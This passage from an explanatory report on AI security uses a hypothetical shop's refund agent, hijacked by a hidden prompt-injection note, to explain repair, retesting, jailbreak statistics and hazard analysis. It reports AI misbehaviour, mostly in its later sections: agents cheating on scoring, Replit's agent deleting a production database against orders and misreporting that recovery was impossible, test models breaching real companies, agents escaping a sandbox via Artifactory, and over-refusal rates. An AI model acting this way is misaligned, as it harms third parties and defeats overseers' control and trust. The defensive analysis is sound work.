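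For each problem, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed methods, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes at a time, and shared their results. They could not copy answers from a stronger model or use the test questions. A method failed if it significantly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

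The agents tried to improve the model on three to five benchmarks at once. The score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect score that the repair closed: (new score − old score) / (1 − old score). If a model resisted 60% of injected instructions before the repair and 80% afterwards, the repair closed half the gap, although one attack in five would still succeed. The overall score was the geometric mean of these scores, which was zero if the model failed to improve on even one benchmark.

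Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. For all ten problems, the best method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had not seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents' best method closed 85% of the gap, while the human ideas closed 20% on average. Comparing the agents' best method with the average human idea overstates the agents' advantage. The best human proposal came much closer to Claude's best method, which performed 20% better.

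The humans were also at a disadvantage because they could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' best result came from about 150 scored attempts. Picking the highest of so many noisy scores exaggerates that result somewhat. Chen and colleagues therefore see the result as evidence for a division of labour, in which agents find promising methods and people refine them. The agents are cheap. At about $4 an hour each, five agents cost $960 for 48 hours, excluding the computing for training, while a researcher at the study's rate of $150 an hour costs $1,200 for eight hours.

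In a further test, agents built on the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 repaired an early version of Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, they had used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. But the agents had optimised the model for the same kind of automated audit that produced the score, so the result may not carry over to other tests.

A monitor found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of scoring higher by chance. None of these attempts was included in the reported results. Chen and colleagues caution that a more determined agent might hide its cheating better.

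They also acknowledge that the approach only works for failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure. They did not test whether the repairs survive extensive further training, and a repair may have damaged abilities that they didn't measure. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn more broadly in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research on tasks that are hard to supervise could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. Prompt injection is easier to check than most problems, because researchers can see from a payment log whether the attack worked.

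### Models with open weights

A developer cannot recall published weights, because anyone who has downloaded the files can keep using them offline and share copies. Users can also leave out any filter the developer publishes with the model, and they can undo much of the model's safety training through fine-tuning.

A repaired version can still help an operator who fears prompt injection and so has every reason to install it, but someone who jailbreaks their own copy will keep the old one. For example, if the refund shop ran an open model on its own server, it could install repaired weights or fine-tune the model itself, while a criminal who used the same model to write fraudulent emails would do neither.

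A developer that has released a model's weights can publish repaired weights together with the hash of the vulnerable file, so that operators can find that file in their inventories. Companies that host the model for others can replace the vulnerable version and add filters. For dangerous knowledge, developers have to do most of the work before release, for example by filtering the training data. Barrett and colleagues recommend staged release or structured access, which lets a developer find and repair problems while it still controls the weights.

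### Repairing the refund agent

Suppose an employee notices nine refunds of $190 to one customer and finds the hidden note. In the first hour, the shop should make the payment service reject all requests from the agent, because the pause button doesn't stop refunds in the queue. Staff should search the mailbox for similar notes and ask the bank to stop any payments that haven't gone through. They should also save the email, the logs, the current prompt and the model version, which engineers will need for the replays. Returning to an earlier model makes sense only if the attack began to work after an update.

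Handling all 3,000 daily refunds by hand would take staff 50 hours a day, so the shop can't keep the agent switched off for long. Once engineers have cleared the queue, the agent can resume with a limit of $50 per customer per day. It will then handle most refunds under $50, and staff will need about 20 hours a day for the rest.

During the first week, engineers replay the email with different prompts. If the attack works about 72% of the time with all of them, the weakness is in the weights, which the shop can't change because it rents the model. The engineers set a permanent daily limit of $200 per customer, make the payment service check for duplicate refunds by item, and delete invisible text from emails. They have a language model write several hundred variants of the note, then train a filter on these and on genuine emails, including some that mention the payments team. The filter sends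 suspicious emails to staff instead of rejecting them. The shop also reports the attack to the model's developer. It restores the $200 limit on single refunds once the repaired system passes its tests.

The developer can use the note and its variants in adversarial training for the next model version. The shop should switch to that version only after its own tests, and keep the payment limits even then, because the new model may still follow a note that nobody has thought of yet. The shop can switch off the filter if the new model resists the attacks without it and most of the emails the filter stops come from honest customers.

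## How do testers check that a repair worked?

Testers run the same attacks on the old and repaired versions and compare how often each one fails. They use attacks the repairers haven't seen. They also check whether the repair has reopened an older flaw or made the system refuse legitimate requests. Repairs to ordinary code usually last, but updating a model can undo an earlier repair to its weights, so testers have to check the repair again after every update.

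### The procedure

Suppose the shop has trained a filter to catch forged notes like the one in white letters. To check the filter, testers need a good record of the original attack. Allahbakhsh and colleagues recommend including how often the attack succeeded and under what conditions it stopped working, so that testers can compare the retest with the original results.

| Step | What the testers do | What counts against the repair |
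|---|---|---|
| Reproduce | Run the attack on the recorded version of the agent | Nothing yet, but if the attack fails here, the test is useless |
| Change | Install the filter and leave everything else alone | Another change went in at the same time |
| Repeat | Send the original email many times | It still works more often than the shop allows |
| Vary | Send rewritten emails that the repairers never saw | Many of them still work |
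| Adapt | Let an attacker probe the filter and revise the attack | The attacker soon gets paid |
| Look back | Run the regression tests | An old attack works again |
| Measure usefulness | Send genuine requests | The agent refuses more of them |
| Watch | Release to a few customers first and read the logs | Payments or complaints that the tests didn't predict |

Testers can easily skip the first step, which is to try the attack on the unrepaired version. If their copy of the agent has a different email program that deletes invisible text, the note in white text will fail on both the old version and the repaired one. Testers who tried only the repaired version would wrongly conclude that the filter had stopped the attack.

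### Why one blocked replay proves little

Suppose the original email worked 20% of the time. A single replay would then fail 80% of the time even if the filter did nothing. Testers would need 14 failures in a row to bring the chance of seeing that result from an unrepaired agent down to about 4% (0.8^14), and they would still have tested only one email.

A retest in only one setting can miss a weakness that appears in another. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts at prompt injection in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning switched on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with additional safeguards.

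A repaired failure can also return in longer conversations. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), models behaved safely almost every time at the start of a conversation, but only about 45% of the time by the 11th turn with a persistent simulated user. If the refund agent answers customers who write back, testers should also check the repair in conversations that last several turns.

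### From 40 successes to 6

The testers now write 200 variants of the note and send each one once to both versions. On the old version 40 succeed, or 20%. On the repaired version 6 succeed, or 3%. To see how far chance could have affected these results, they can calculate a Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion *p* measured in *n* trials:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

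For 95% confidence, *z* is 1.96. With *p* = 0.03 and *n* = 200, the interval runs from about 1.4% to 6.4%, compared with 15% to 26% for the old version. The two ranges are far apart, so the filter almost certainly helped.

Whether the repair helped enough depends on the limit the shop set beforehand. If that limit was 5%, the measured 3% looks like a pass, but the true rate could be above 6%. If 30 of 1,000 variants succeeded, the interval would narrow to 2.1–4.3%, and the shop could accept the result. Even at a true rate of 3%, a thief who sends ten different variants has a 26% chance of getting at least one payment, if the attempts are independent.

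The interval applies only to variants written in the same way as the 200. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026), a study of attacks in English and Mexican Spanish, found that the prompt explained more of the variation in results than the model did. Testers should therefore send the same variants to both versions, and include other languages if customers use them. They should also keep the variants secret, because a model trained on them could seem more robust than it is. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak defences, reports two experiments that checked whether newer models seemed more robust only because their training data included a public test set.

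### When a repair costs more than it saves

A filter that blocked every email would reduce the attack success rate to zero, but it would also block legitimate requests. The testers therefore send legitimate requests too and measure how many the agent wrongly refuses. Suppose this rate rises from 1% before the repair to 3% afterwards. With 3,000 legitimate requests a day, wrong refusals rise from 30 to 90. If each wrong refusal costs the shop $15 in staff time and lost business, the extra 60 cost $900 a day.

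To estimate the benefit, suppose ten emails a day come from thieves and each successful theft costs the shop $190. Cutting the success rate from 20% to 3% saves 10 × 0.17 × $190, or $323 a day. The repair stops most of the fraud but still leaves the shop $577 a day worse off. It would break even at about 28 hostile emails a day. If the filter instead forwards suspicious emails to staff at a cost of $1 each, the extra 60 cost only $60 a day, well below the $323 saved.

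A test with 200 genuine emails would often miss a rise in wrong refusals from 1% to 3%. Testers would expect two wrong refusals before the repair and six after it, and chance could easily produce that difference. They would need roughly 800 emails for each version to detect the rise reliably.

Anthropic reports the same side effect in Claude Sonnet 5, which refused malicious requests in cyber-related coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, because it flagged science questions as biology or cybersecurity. The trade-off isn't inevitable, though. Anthropic found that Opus 5 kept a high rate of harmless responses to harmful requests while refusing fewer benign ones than most recent models.

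### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

The 200 variants stay the same whatever the repairers do, but a thief who meets a filter will try to get around it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) showed how much this difference matters by attacking 12 published defences. Most of these had let through almost no attacks in their developers' own tests. Some added instructions to the prompt, some trained the model on known attacks, some filtered inputs or outputs, and some relied on a check meant to be hidden from the attacker.

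The researchers used automated methods to adapt their attacks to each defence, and more than 500 people took part in a competition. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. One model trained to resist prompt injection failed in 2% of cases on a fixed test but in 96% under the adapted attack. On a selected group of scenarios, automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them.

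These figures show that the defences can be broken, but they give little indication of how much effort a thief would need. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker ample computing power, and when they attacked filters, their program had access to the filter's confidence score, whereas a customer of the shop would see only whether a refund arrived. Still, a developer who reports a near-zero attack success rate on a fixed list of attacks has shown only that the defence stops the attacks on that list.

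Later evaluations found the same gap between fixed and adaptive attacks, though both succeeded much less often. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested Anthropic's models with 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed disguises, such as encoding the request, worked in 0.17% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. An attack program that revised its prompts after each response succeeded on 8.5% of the requests with Opus 4.8 and 5.0% with Fable 5.

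Resistance to prompt injection has also improved. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. In a later test, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 worked in 129 browser scenarios. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 2.3% in similar scenarios.

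It is hard to tell how much of the drop from 90% comes from better defences. Nasr and colleagues chose an attack for each defence and devoted substantial resources to it, while the later tests ran more standardised attacks on whole commercial models. This difference may matter, because Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attempt by weaker attack programs but failed in a third of scenarios against the strongest.

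### A mathematical model of repeated repair

Even if no single repair is complete, repeated testing and repair might eventually fix every vulnerability. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) works out when this would happen. In its model, the defender keeps updating the guardrails, whereas Vassilev considers a fixed set. In round *t*, X_t is the set of possible attacks, and D_t, the defended set, contains the attacks that the current defence stops. If the system's output varies, "stops" can mean that the attack succeeds less often than a chosen limit. The attacks in X_t but outside D_t are still open.

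For a fixed and finite set of *N* attacks, three conditions are sufficient:

- Testers have at least a probability ε of finding any given open attack in each round.
- Every attack they find is in the defended set by the next round.
- The defended set never loses a member, which in symbols is D_t ⊆ D_{t+1}.

An open attack then stays open after one round with a probability of at most 1 − ε, and after *t* rounds with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^*t*. The chance that any of the *N* attacks is still open after *t* rounds is at most the sum of these bounds, *N*(1 − ε)^*t*, which falls towards zero as *t* grows. With 1,000 attacks and a 1% chance of finding each one per round, about 990 rounds give 95% confidence that none is left.

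Testers can close all the known attacks much sooner if each repair covers a whole family of them. Suppose 200 attacks still work, they form ten equal families, and testers try one of the 200 at random in each round. Closing them all takes 1,176 rounds on average if each repair stops only the attack just tried, but 29 if it stops the whole family.

The guarantee weakens if new tools or longer conversations keep making new attacks possible. Testers will still block each attack eventually, but they may never reach a point where every attack is blocked.

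They then model how much a defender should spend as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a choice and the other responds after seeing it. The defender first chooses *m*, the rate at which testers find a flaw, and μ, the rate at which staff close it after a successful attack. The attacker then chooses effort *a*, at a cost of *c* per unit. For each unit of effort, the attacker finds the flaw at rate *r*, and an open flaw yields *v* per day.

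The attacker finds the flaw first with probability *ra*/(*ra* + *m*) and can use it for 1/μ days on average, so the expected profit is (*v*/μ) × *ra*/(*ra* + *m*) − *ca*. Before costs, the first small amount of effort earns *vr*/(*m*μ) per unit and any further effort earns less, so no attack is profitable if *m*μ ≥ *vr*/*c*.

Suppose an open flaw in the refund agent earns the thief $400 a day, and a unit of the thief's effort costs $100 and finds a flaw in four days on average. Then *vr*/*c* is 400 × 0.25 / 100, or 1. If the shop's own testers would take ten days to find the flaw, staff have to end a successful attack within 2.4 hours on average to deter the thief. If the testers would take two days, staff have twelve hours. Faster discovery can therefore make up for slower repair, and vice versa. If deterrence would cost more than the fraud it prevents, the shop does better to accept some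 losses. Majumdar and Chavan chose the values in their simulations for illustration, so the paper doesn't show what deterrence would cost a real company.

### Which assumptions fail for learned models

Majumdar and Chavan assume in their model that every flaw the testers detect is real, that the testers repair it, and that the repair lasts. They acknowledge that a company would have to show that these assumptions hold for its own system.

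Detection is often wrong. In Franco's study, a quick automatic scorer flagged apparently successful attacks, and a panel of five models from different companies then judged them. For one attack method against Opus 4.8, the panel confirmed only 15.5% of the flagged cases. A developer who tried to repair the rest would train the model to refuse requests it had handled acceptably.

The theorem can still hold when some repairs fail. If a repair works only half the time, the process takes about twice as long, provided the failed attempts do no damage. The discovery condition is harder to meet, because running more rounds doesn't help if the attack program never produces a certain kind of attack.

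Retention is the condition that learned models are most likely to break. If an engineer adds a check for duplicate refunds to the payment service, later changes to the prompt can't remove it. But further training adjusts the same weights that earlier repairs to the model depend on. Suppose the developer has closed 100 attacks through training, and each update has a 2% chance of reopening each one. On average, two come back with every update. If testers also find and close two attacks per update, the number of closed attacks stays at about 100.

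### Measured regressions between versions

Franco's results include a case of this kind. Two of the attack methods ran against all three models on the same 7,826 requests. One searched adaptively, and the other tried once to persuade the model by reframing the request.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both methods together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Adaptive search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
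| Single persuasion attempt | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Share of attempts that the model answered | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Adaptive search, answered attempts only | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion, answered attempts only | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

The newest model, Fable 5.1, did worst, although it improved on one weakness. Adaptive attacks on child-safety requests succeeded 5.5% of the time, compared with 10.2% against Fable 5. But persuasion was about 18 times as effective against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5. Much of Fable 5's advantage against adaptive search came from declining to answer more often, since the gap nearly closes when only answered attempts are counted. Fable 5.1's greater willingness to answer doesn't explain the difference in persuasion, which remains under the same count.

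Franco used a newer attack program against Fable 5.1 than against the other two, which may have inflated Fable 5.1's rates, and considers the direction of the change more reliable than its size. Anthropic's own tests support that direction. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share weights, reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but did better than any earlier Claude model on an external test of indirect prompt injection. A shop that worries about forged notes might reasonably install Fable 5.1, while a company that runs a public chat service might wait.

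Anthropic found that Mythos 5, an earlier release, handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than before. The company largely dealt with this by changing the prompt on claude.ai, its own chat service, and left fixing the problem through training to later models. A business that uses the model through an API writes its own prompt, so it can't assume it has received such a repair.

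Full retraining causes another problem for regression tests, which Chang, Kuo and colleagues examined in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026). They took 75 models that other researchers had trained on 25 data sets, three per data set, each with different random starting conditions. They gave each model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, and tested the resulting 150 models on about 3,200 jailbreak prompts.

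Two models that differed only in their safety training failed on nearly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984. When their original training runs also differed, the correlation fell to 0.811, even though the data were the same. The most effective of 91 attack templates was the same for both models in 67% of pairs in the first case and 27% in the second.

Old attacks are still somewhat useful for testing after a model is retrained. The most effective 10% of attack prompts for one model worked 93% as often on a second model trained separately on the same data. Old attacks can therefore become about 7% less effective without any repair, and the new model may have weaknesses that the old list doesn't cover. A developer who retrains a model therefore needs to search for new attacks as well as run the regression tests. The models studied had at most a billion parameters, so the effect may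 differ in far larger commercial models.

### Telling a real repair from a relabelled failure

The reported success rate of attacks can fall even when the system hasn't changed, because it depends on how testers count successes. For Opus 4.8, the rate is 10.39% if one vote from Franco's five judges is enough to count an attack as successful, and 1.37% if all five have to agree. A developer who switched from the first rule to the second between tests could report a sevenfold improvement without changing the model. *JailMeter* (2026) applied a new criterion to 11 published jailbreak methods and found that some worked much less often than their inventors had reported. Testers who adopt a stricter criterion, which may well be better, have to apply it to the system both before and after the repair.

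The result also depends on how much of each response the judge reads. In a sample of successful persuasion attacks on Fable 5.1, about a fifth of the responses opened with what looked like a refusal or a warning and then supplied the forbidden content. A judge that read only the opening would count these as refusals, so training that taught a model to add such openings would look like a repair.

Majumdar and Chavan propose a growing list of attacks that a filter must block and a list of harmless prompts that it must let through. Every update to the filter has to satisfy both lists, and they built a prototype that checks this with Lean, a program for verifying proofs. Such a check would immediately reveal an update that undid an earlier repair. But a filter that had only memorised the listed attacks would also pass, so testers still need attack variants that the repairers haven't seen.

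To judge whether a repair is real, an outsider needs at least:

- the exact versions tested, including the prompt, filters and tools;
- a definition of failure that someone wrote down before the repair;
- the number of attempts and successes for both versions, with the same variants and the same judge;
- full responses and logs of actions, so that someone else can judge them again;
- results from attackers who knew about the repair and could adapt to it;
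- the share of attempts that the system left unanswered, and of genuine requests that it refused;
- the regression results, including a reason for every test that the developer dropped.

The payment log is the best of this evidence for the refund agent, but access to the old version matters almost as much. If the developer has already withdrawn the old version, an outsider can show that attacks fail now, but not that the same attacks would have worked before.

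## How are accidents prevented in deployment?

Operators prevent accidents by working out in advance how a system's ordinary actions could cause harm, limiting the damage any one action can do, and watching the system while it runs. Attack tests and repairs don't cover accidents well, because accidents can happen without an attacker and even when every component works as specified.

### How an accident differs from an attack

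Once someone has recognised a hazard, accidents are easier to predict than attacks, because an attacker looks for the weakest point in a system and adapts to each new safeguard. The undelivered parcels that the shop refunded by mistake came back at about five a day, and a new check on refunds would not have changed that rate. A safeguard against these accidents that works this month will probably work next month too, unless the shop's business changes.

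In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that serves American intelligence agencies, also distinguishes unintentional from intentional incidents in slides for a government workshop. It counts unauthorised decisions, user error and data drift (gradual change in the data a system receives) among the unintentional incidents, and backdoors and data poisoning among the intentional ones.

Bloomfield and Rushby trace many accidents like the parcel one to engineers drawing the system's boundary too narrowly, so that they considered the machine and its immediate users but overlooked the wider organisation. At the shop, the engineers considered the agent, the order database and the payment service but left out the warehouse.

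### Hazard analysis in four steps

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards before they cause harm. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it, and the *STPA Handbook* (2018), which she wrote with John Thomas, explains it. STPA treats an accident as a failure of control, in which a person or a machine gave an instruction that was unsafe in the circumstances, even if no part broke.

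Analysts first list the losses that the owner can't accept and the hazards that could lead to them. The shop might name three losses: paying money it doesn't owe, leaving customers without money they are owed, and exposing private data. The matching hazards are that the system issues a refund that isn't due, fails to issue one that is, or shows one customer's data to another. Dishonest customers are not a hazard in this sense, because the shop can't control whether they exist.

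Next, they draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives instructions to whom and what information comes back. The shop's managers set limits for the staff and the agent. Staff can approve refunds or pause the agent, and the agent sends requests to the payment service, which instructs the bank. Information comes back through the payment log, customers' emails and the order records. Warehouse scanners update the order records, so the warehouse belongs in the diagram even though nobody there deals with the agent.

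The third step is to ask how each instruction could be unsafe. STPA uses the same four possibilities for every instruction, which makes it harder to overlook one.

| How the instruction can be unsafe | "Refund this order", from the agent | "Pause", from staff |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The customer has sent a lamp back but gets no money | Odd payments continue overnight |
| Given when it causes harm | The parcel is about to go out to the customer again | Customers miss refunds that the shop had promised for that day |
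| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The money goes out before anyone opens the box, which is empty | The bank has already paid |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Doesn't apply, since a refund is a single action | Staff restart the agent before they have cleared the queue |

In the last step, analysts work out scenarios that would lead to these instructions and choose a safeguard for each scenario. Many scenarios involve wrong or missing information rather than a bad decision.

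| Hazard | Scenario | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Unowed refund | The scanner uses one code for returned and undelivered parcels | Separate codes, and no refund until warehouse staff have confirmed the contents |
| Unowed refund | The bank pays but its confirmation gets lost, so the agent asks again | A unique number for each refund, so that the bank can reject a repeat |
| Owed refund left unpaid | The agent misreads an email and files it as a question | A daily list of returned goods without a refund, for staff to check |
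| Exposed data | Two customers share a name, and the agent opens the wrong order | A database that releases only orders from the sender's verified account |

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, Jatho and colleagues used STPA to analyse real AI systems for monitoring drug prescriptions and for face recognition in criminal justice. In both cases, the analysts found hazards that nobody had recognised before. But STPA doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is, and, as with threat modelling, the result depends on who takes part.

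### What each safeguard can stop

Some safeguards work against many hazards at once, including ones that the analysis missed.

| Safeguard | At the shop | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege (only the rights that the job requires) | The agent can read orders and request refunds, but can't change or delete records | A wrong refund within its rights |
| Isolation | The agent's server can reach only the mailbox, the order database and the payment service | Harm through those three connections |
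| Spending and rate limits | A daily limit for each customer and another for all customers together | Many small errors below the limits |
| Approval before irreversible actions | Staff confirm every refund to a new bank account | Staff approve a wrong one |
| Staged release | A new version handles 5% of refunds for a week | Rare faults stay hidden |
| Backups | An hourly copy of the order database, which the agent can't reach | Nobody can copy back money or private data that has left the shop |
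| Manual fallback | Staff can pay refunds without the agent | A backlog, because they can't handle 3,000 a day |
| Automatic halt | Payments stop when the hourly total is unusually high | Slow losses go unnoticed |

A spending limit caps the loss from a fault, even if nobody foresaw the fault. Suppose the shop normally refunds $150,000 a day and sets a total daily limit of $180,000. If legitimate refunds continue as usual, a fault can add at most $30,000 a day, or $60,000 if staff take two days to notice it.

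Staged release reduces the harm from a new fault but may not reveal it. Suppose a shop processes 21,000 refunds a week and a new version gets one in 1,000 wrong. Using the new version for 5% of refunds would produce about one error in a week, compared with 21 at full release. However, there is about a 35% chance that those 1,050 refunds would contain no errors, and the shop could then release the faulty version to everyone.

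The automatic halt in the table would not have caught the parcel accident. Five extra refunds are undetectable among 3,000 because the daily total varies by about 55 by chance, even if customers ask for refunds independently. A better trigger would compare refunds with the goods back on the shelf. Five refunds without matching goods would then stand out on the first day.

TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, by the chief executive of the software company Coder, describes a draft system from March 2026 for scoring the strength of isolation. The system scores each of seven layers, such as files, network connections and credentials, from 0 to 4. A rule that the isolated program can ignore scores 1, so a sentence in the prompt that forbids internet access would score 1 at best. A rule that the operating system enforces irreversibly scores 3.

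Defence in depth means using several safeguards together, and Bloomfield and Rushby recommend it for components that nobody can fully analyse. The benefit depends on whether the safeguards fail independently. Two checks that each miss one wrong refund in ten will together miss one in 100 if their errors are unrelated. But if both rely on the same order record, an error in that record can make both miss the same wrong refund, and the second check may add nothing.

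### Human approval when requests are frequent

People approve most of an agent's permission requests and become accustomed to saying yes. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, accepted 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that users were careless.

Hospitals have longer experience with people dismissing software warnings. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of computer warnings about drug safety. Many of these overrides were justified because the software often warned about minor risks, but frequent unimportant warnings also make it easier to dismiss an important one.

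Rare errors are also harder to spot than common ones. In an experiment that Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in 2005, people searched cluttered images for a particular type of object, much as airport staff search luggage. They missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

It is uncertain how far this applies to refunds. If an employee can review 480 requests in a day and 1% of them are wrong, she will see about five wrong requests. At a miss rate of 30%, she will approve one or two of those. Human approval therefore reduces errors, but it is a poor choice as the only safeguard for irreversible payments.

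The shop can make approval more effective by asking for it less often. Anthropic found in 2025 that isolating Claude Code from the rest of a user's computer cut permission requests by 84% in internal use, because many actions could no longer do harm outside the isolated area. Staff could approve refunds to new bank accounts and let the agent issue store-credit refunds without approval, because the shop can cancel unused credit.

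The shop can also measure how well its staff check requests. Suppose managers mix 50 deliberately wrong requests into a month's work and block any payments on them. If staff catch 40, their catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%.

### Replit's agent deletes a production database

Replit lets people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs the software business community SaaStr, was using it to build an application. The main sources are his posts during the project and the public reply from Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad.

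Lemkin had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, but it ran a command that wiped the production database. This database held the application's live data, including records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried a rollback and it worked.

This was a deployment accident. Nobody attacked the system, and the database correctly carried out a valid command. The ban on changes existed only as text in a conversation, while the agent's database permissions still allowed it to delete live data. Development work used the same database as live data, so a mistake during development destroyed live data.

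The main missing safeguard was isolation of the development database from the production database, which would have confined the damage to test data. Least privilege or required approval for destructive commands could also have prevented the deletion. The backup worked, but Lemkin might have given up on it if he had trusted the agent's account. Masad called the deletion unacceptable and announced automatic separation of the two databases and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

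### Anthropic's tests reach real organisations

The second case happened in testing. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems at three organisations. The models were doing exercises in which they had to break into fictional companies and find hidden information. An outside partner supplied the test environment.

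Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and this partner, the test machines had a live internet connection, although the prompt described an offline simulation. The models initially treated the real systems they came across as part of the exercise. *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the three models (Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model) behaved differently once there was evidence that the targets were real. In one run, a model published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it.

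The test environment did not block outgoing connections, and someone should have checked this from inside it before the first run. A program on the test machine could have tried to open a few public websites, and a single success would have revealed the mistake. Monitoring outgoing traffic could also have revealed it much sooner. The earliest incident was in April, but Anthropic did not start its review until 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that the company suspended all its cyber evaluations that day, found all three incidents by the next day and notified the organisations on 27 July.

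Occasional spot checks would probably have missed the problem. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that Anthropic found six affected runs among the 141,006 it reviewed. If staff had read 1,000 runs at random, they would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* notes that two of the affected organisations Anthropic reached had not detected the activity themselves.

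OpenAI had a similar accident in an environment from the testing company Irregular. The target's fictional name happened to match a real domain, and the model attacked the real site. Irregular later concluded that a single problem in one test scenario had caused the incidents its customers disclosed.

### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

In the third case, which also happened in testing, OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier meant to isolate them, whereas Anthropic's models had used a connection that should not have existed. The agents were working on ExploitGym, which tests the ability to exploit 898 real software flaws. OpenAI attributes the break-in mainly to an unreleased research model that ran with reduced safeguards.

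The isolated machines could obtain software only through Artifactory, a service that stores and distributes packages. According to the table of contents of OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents used Artifactory in an unexpected way to exchange messages in May, compromised it and caused an outage in early July, and then exploited a separate, previously unknown flaw in it to get out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some of the warning signs and failed to act on others.

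Dubach compiled a timeline from Hugging Face's records. The first recovered action was on 9 July, the agents entered the company's production systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. The daily totals add up to 17,613 actions.

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for the answers to the test in Hugging Face's data. OpenAI had already said that the agents had no malicious intent and were only trying to solve the evaluation. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so the intrusion was an accident on OpenAI's part.

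The tests lacked two safeguards: complete isolation and a rule to halt them after an early warning. In IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox—and caused chaos*, Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos says that such a test belongs on machines with no internet connection. If OpenAI had stopped the runs after the outage in early July and found its cause, the agents might never have reached Hugging Face.

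### What the two test incidents teach operators

An ordinary business runs its agents in very different conditions from those in the two test incidents. Both involved models whose task was to break into computers, and OpenAI had also removed filters that customers' versions have. Mondaq's *Your AI Vendor's Test Just Broke Containment* (2026) argues that careful deployment can largely prevent such accidents, because the failure was in the environment, and a business controls its own. This is reasonable for a refund agent, as long as someone checks that the environment matches the plan.

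The shop's engineers should try to reach forbidden systems from the agent's own server before launch and after every change to the network. They should treat each permitted service as a possible route out, as Artifactory was. In tests, they should give invented customers email addresses on domains reserved for examples, so that no real person receives a message. They should also investigate odd but harmless behaviour, such as an agent leaving notes for itself in order records, before it causes a loss.

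If the shop hires an outside tester for its agent, it also depends on that tester's environment. SC Media recommends asking whether the tester could identify, three months later, which runs used a faulty configuration. The tester can do this only if it has recorded the version and settings for every run.

### Monitoring a running system

Tests before release can't reproduce every condition of real use, so operators also have to monitor systems after release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), which NIST published in March as AI 800-4, examines how organisations do this. It draws on three workshops and 87 papers, sorts monitoring into six categories, and names difficulties in each.

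| Category | What the shop could watch | A difficulty that Rao and colleagues name |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Refunds that staff would have decided differently | Detecting drift |
| Operation | Time from email to refund | Collecting logs from many separate systems |
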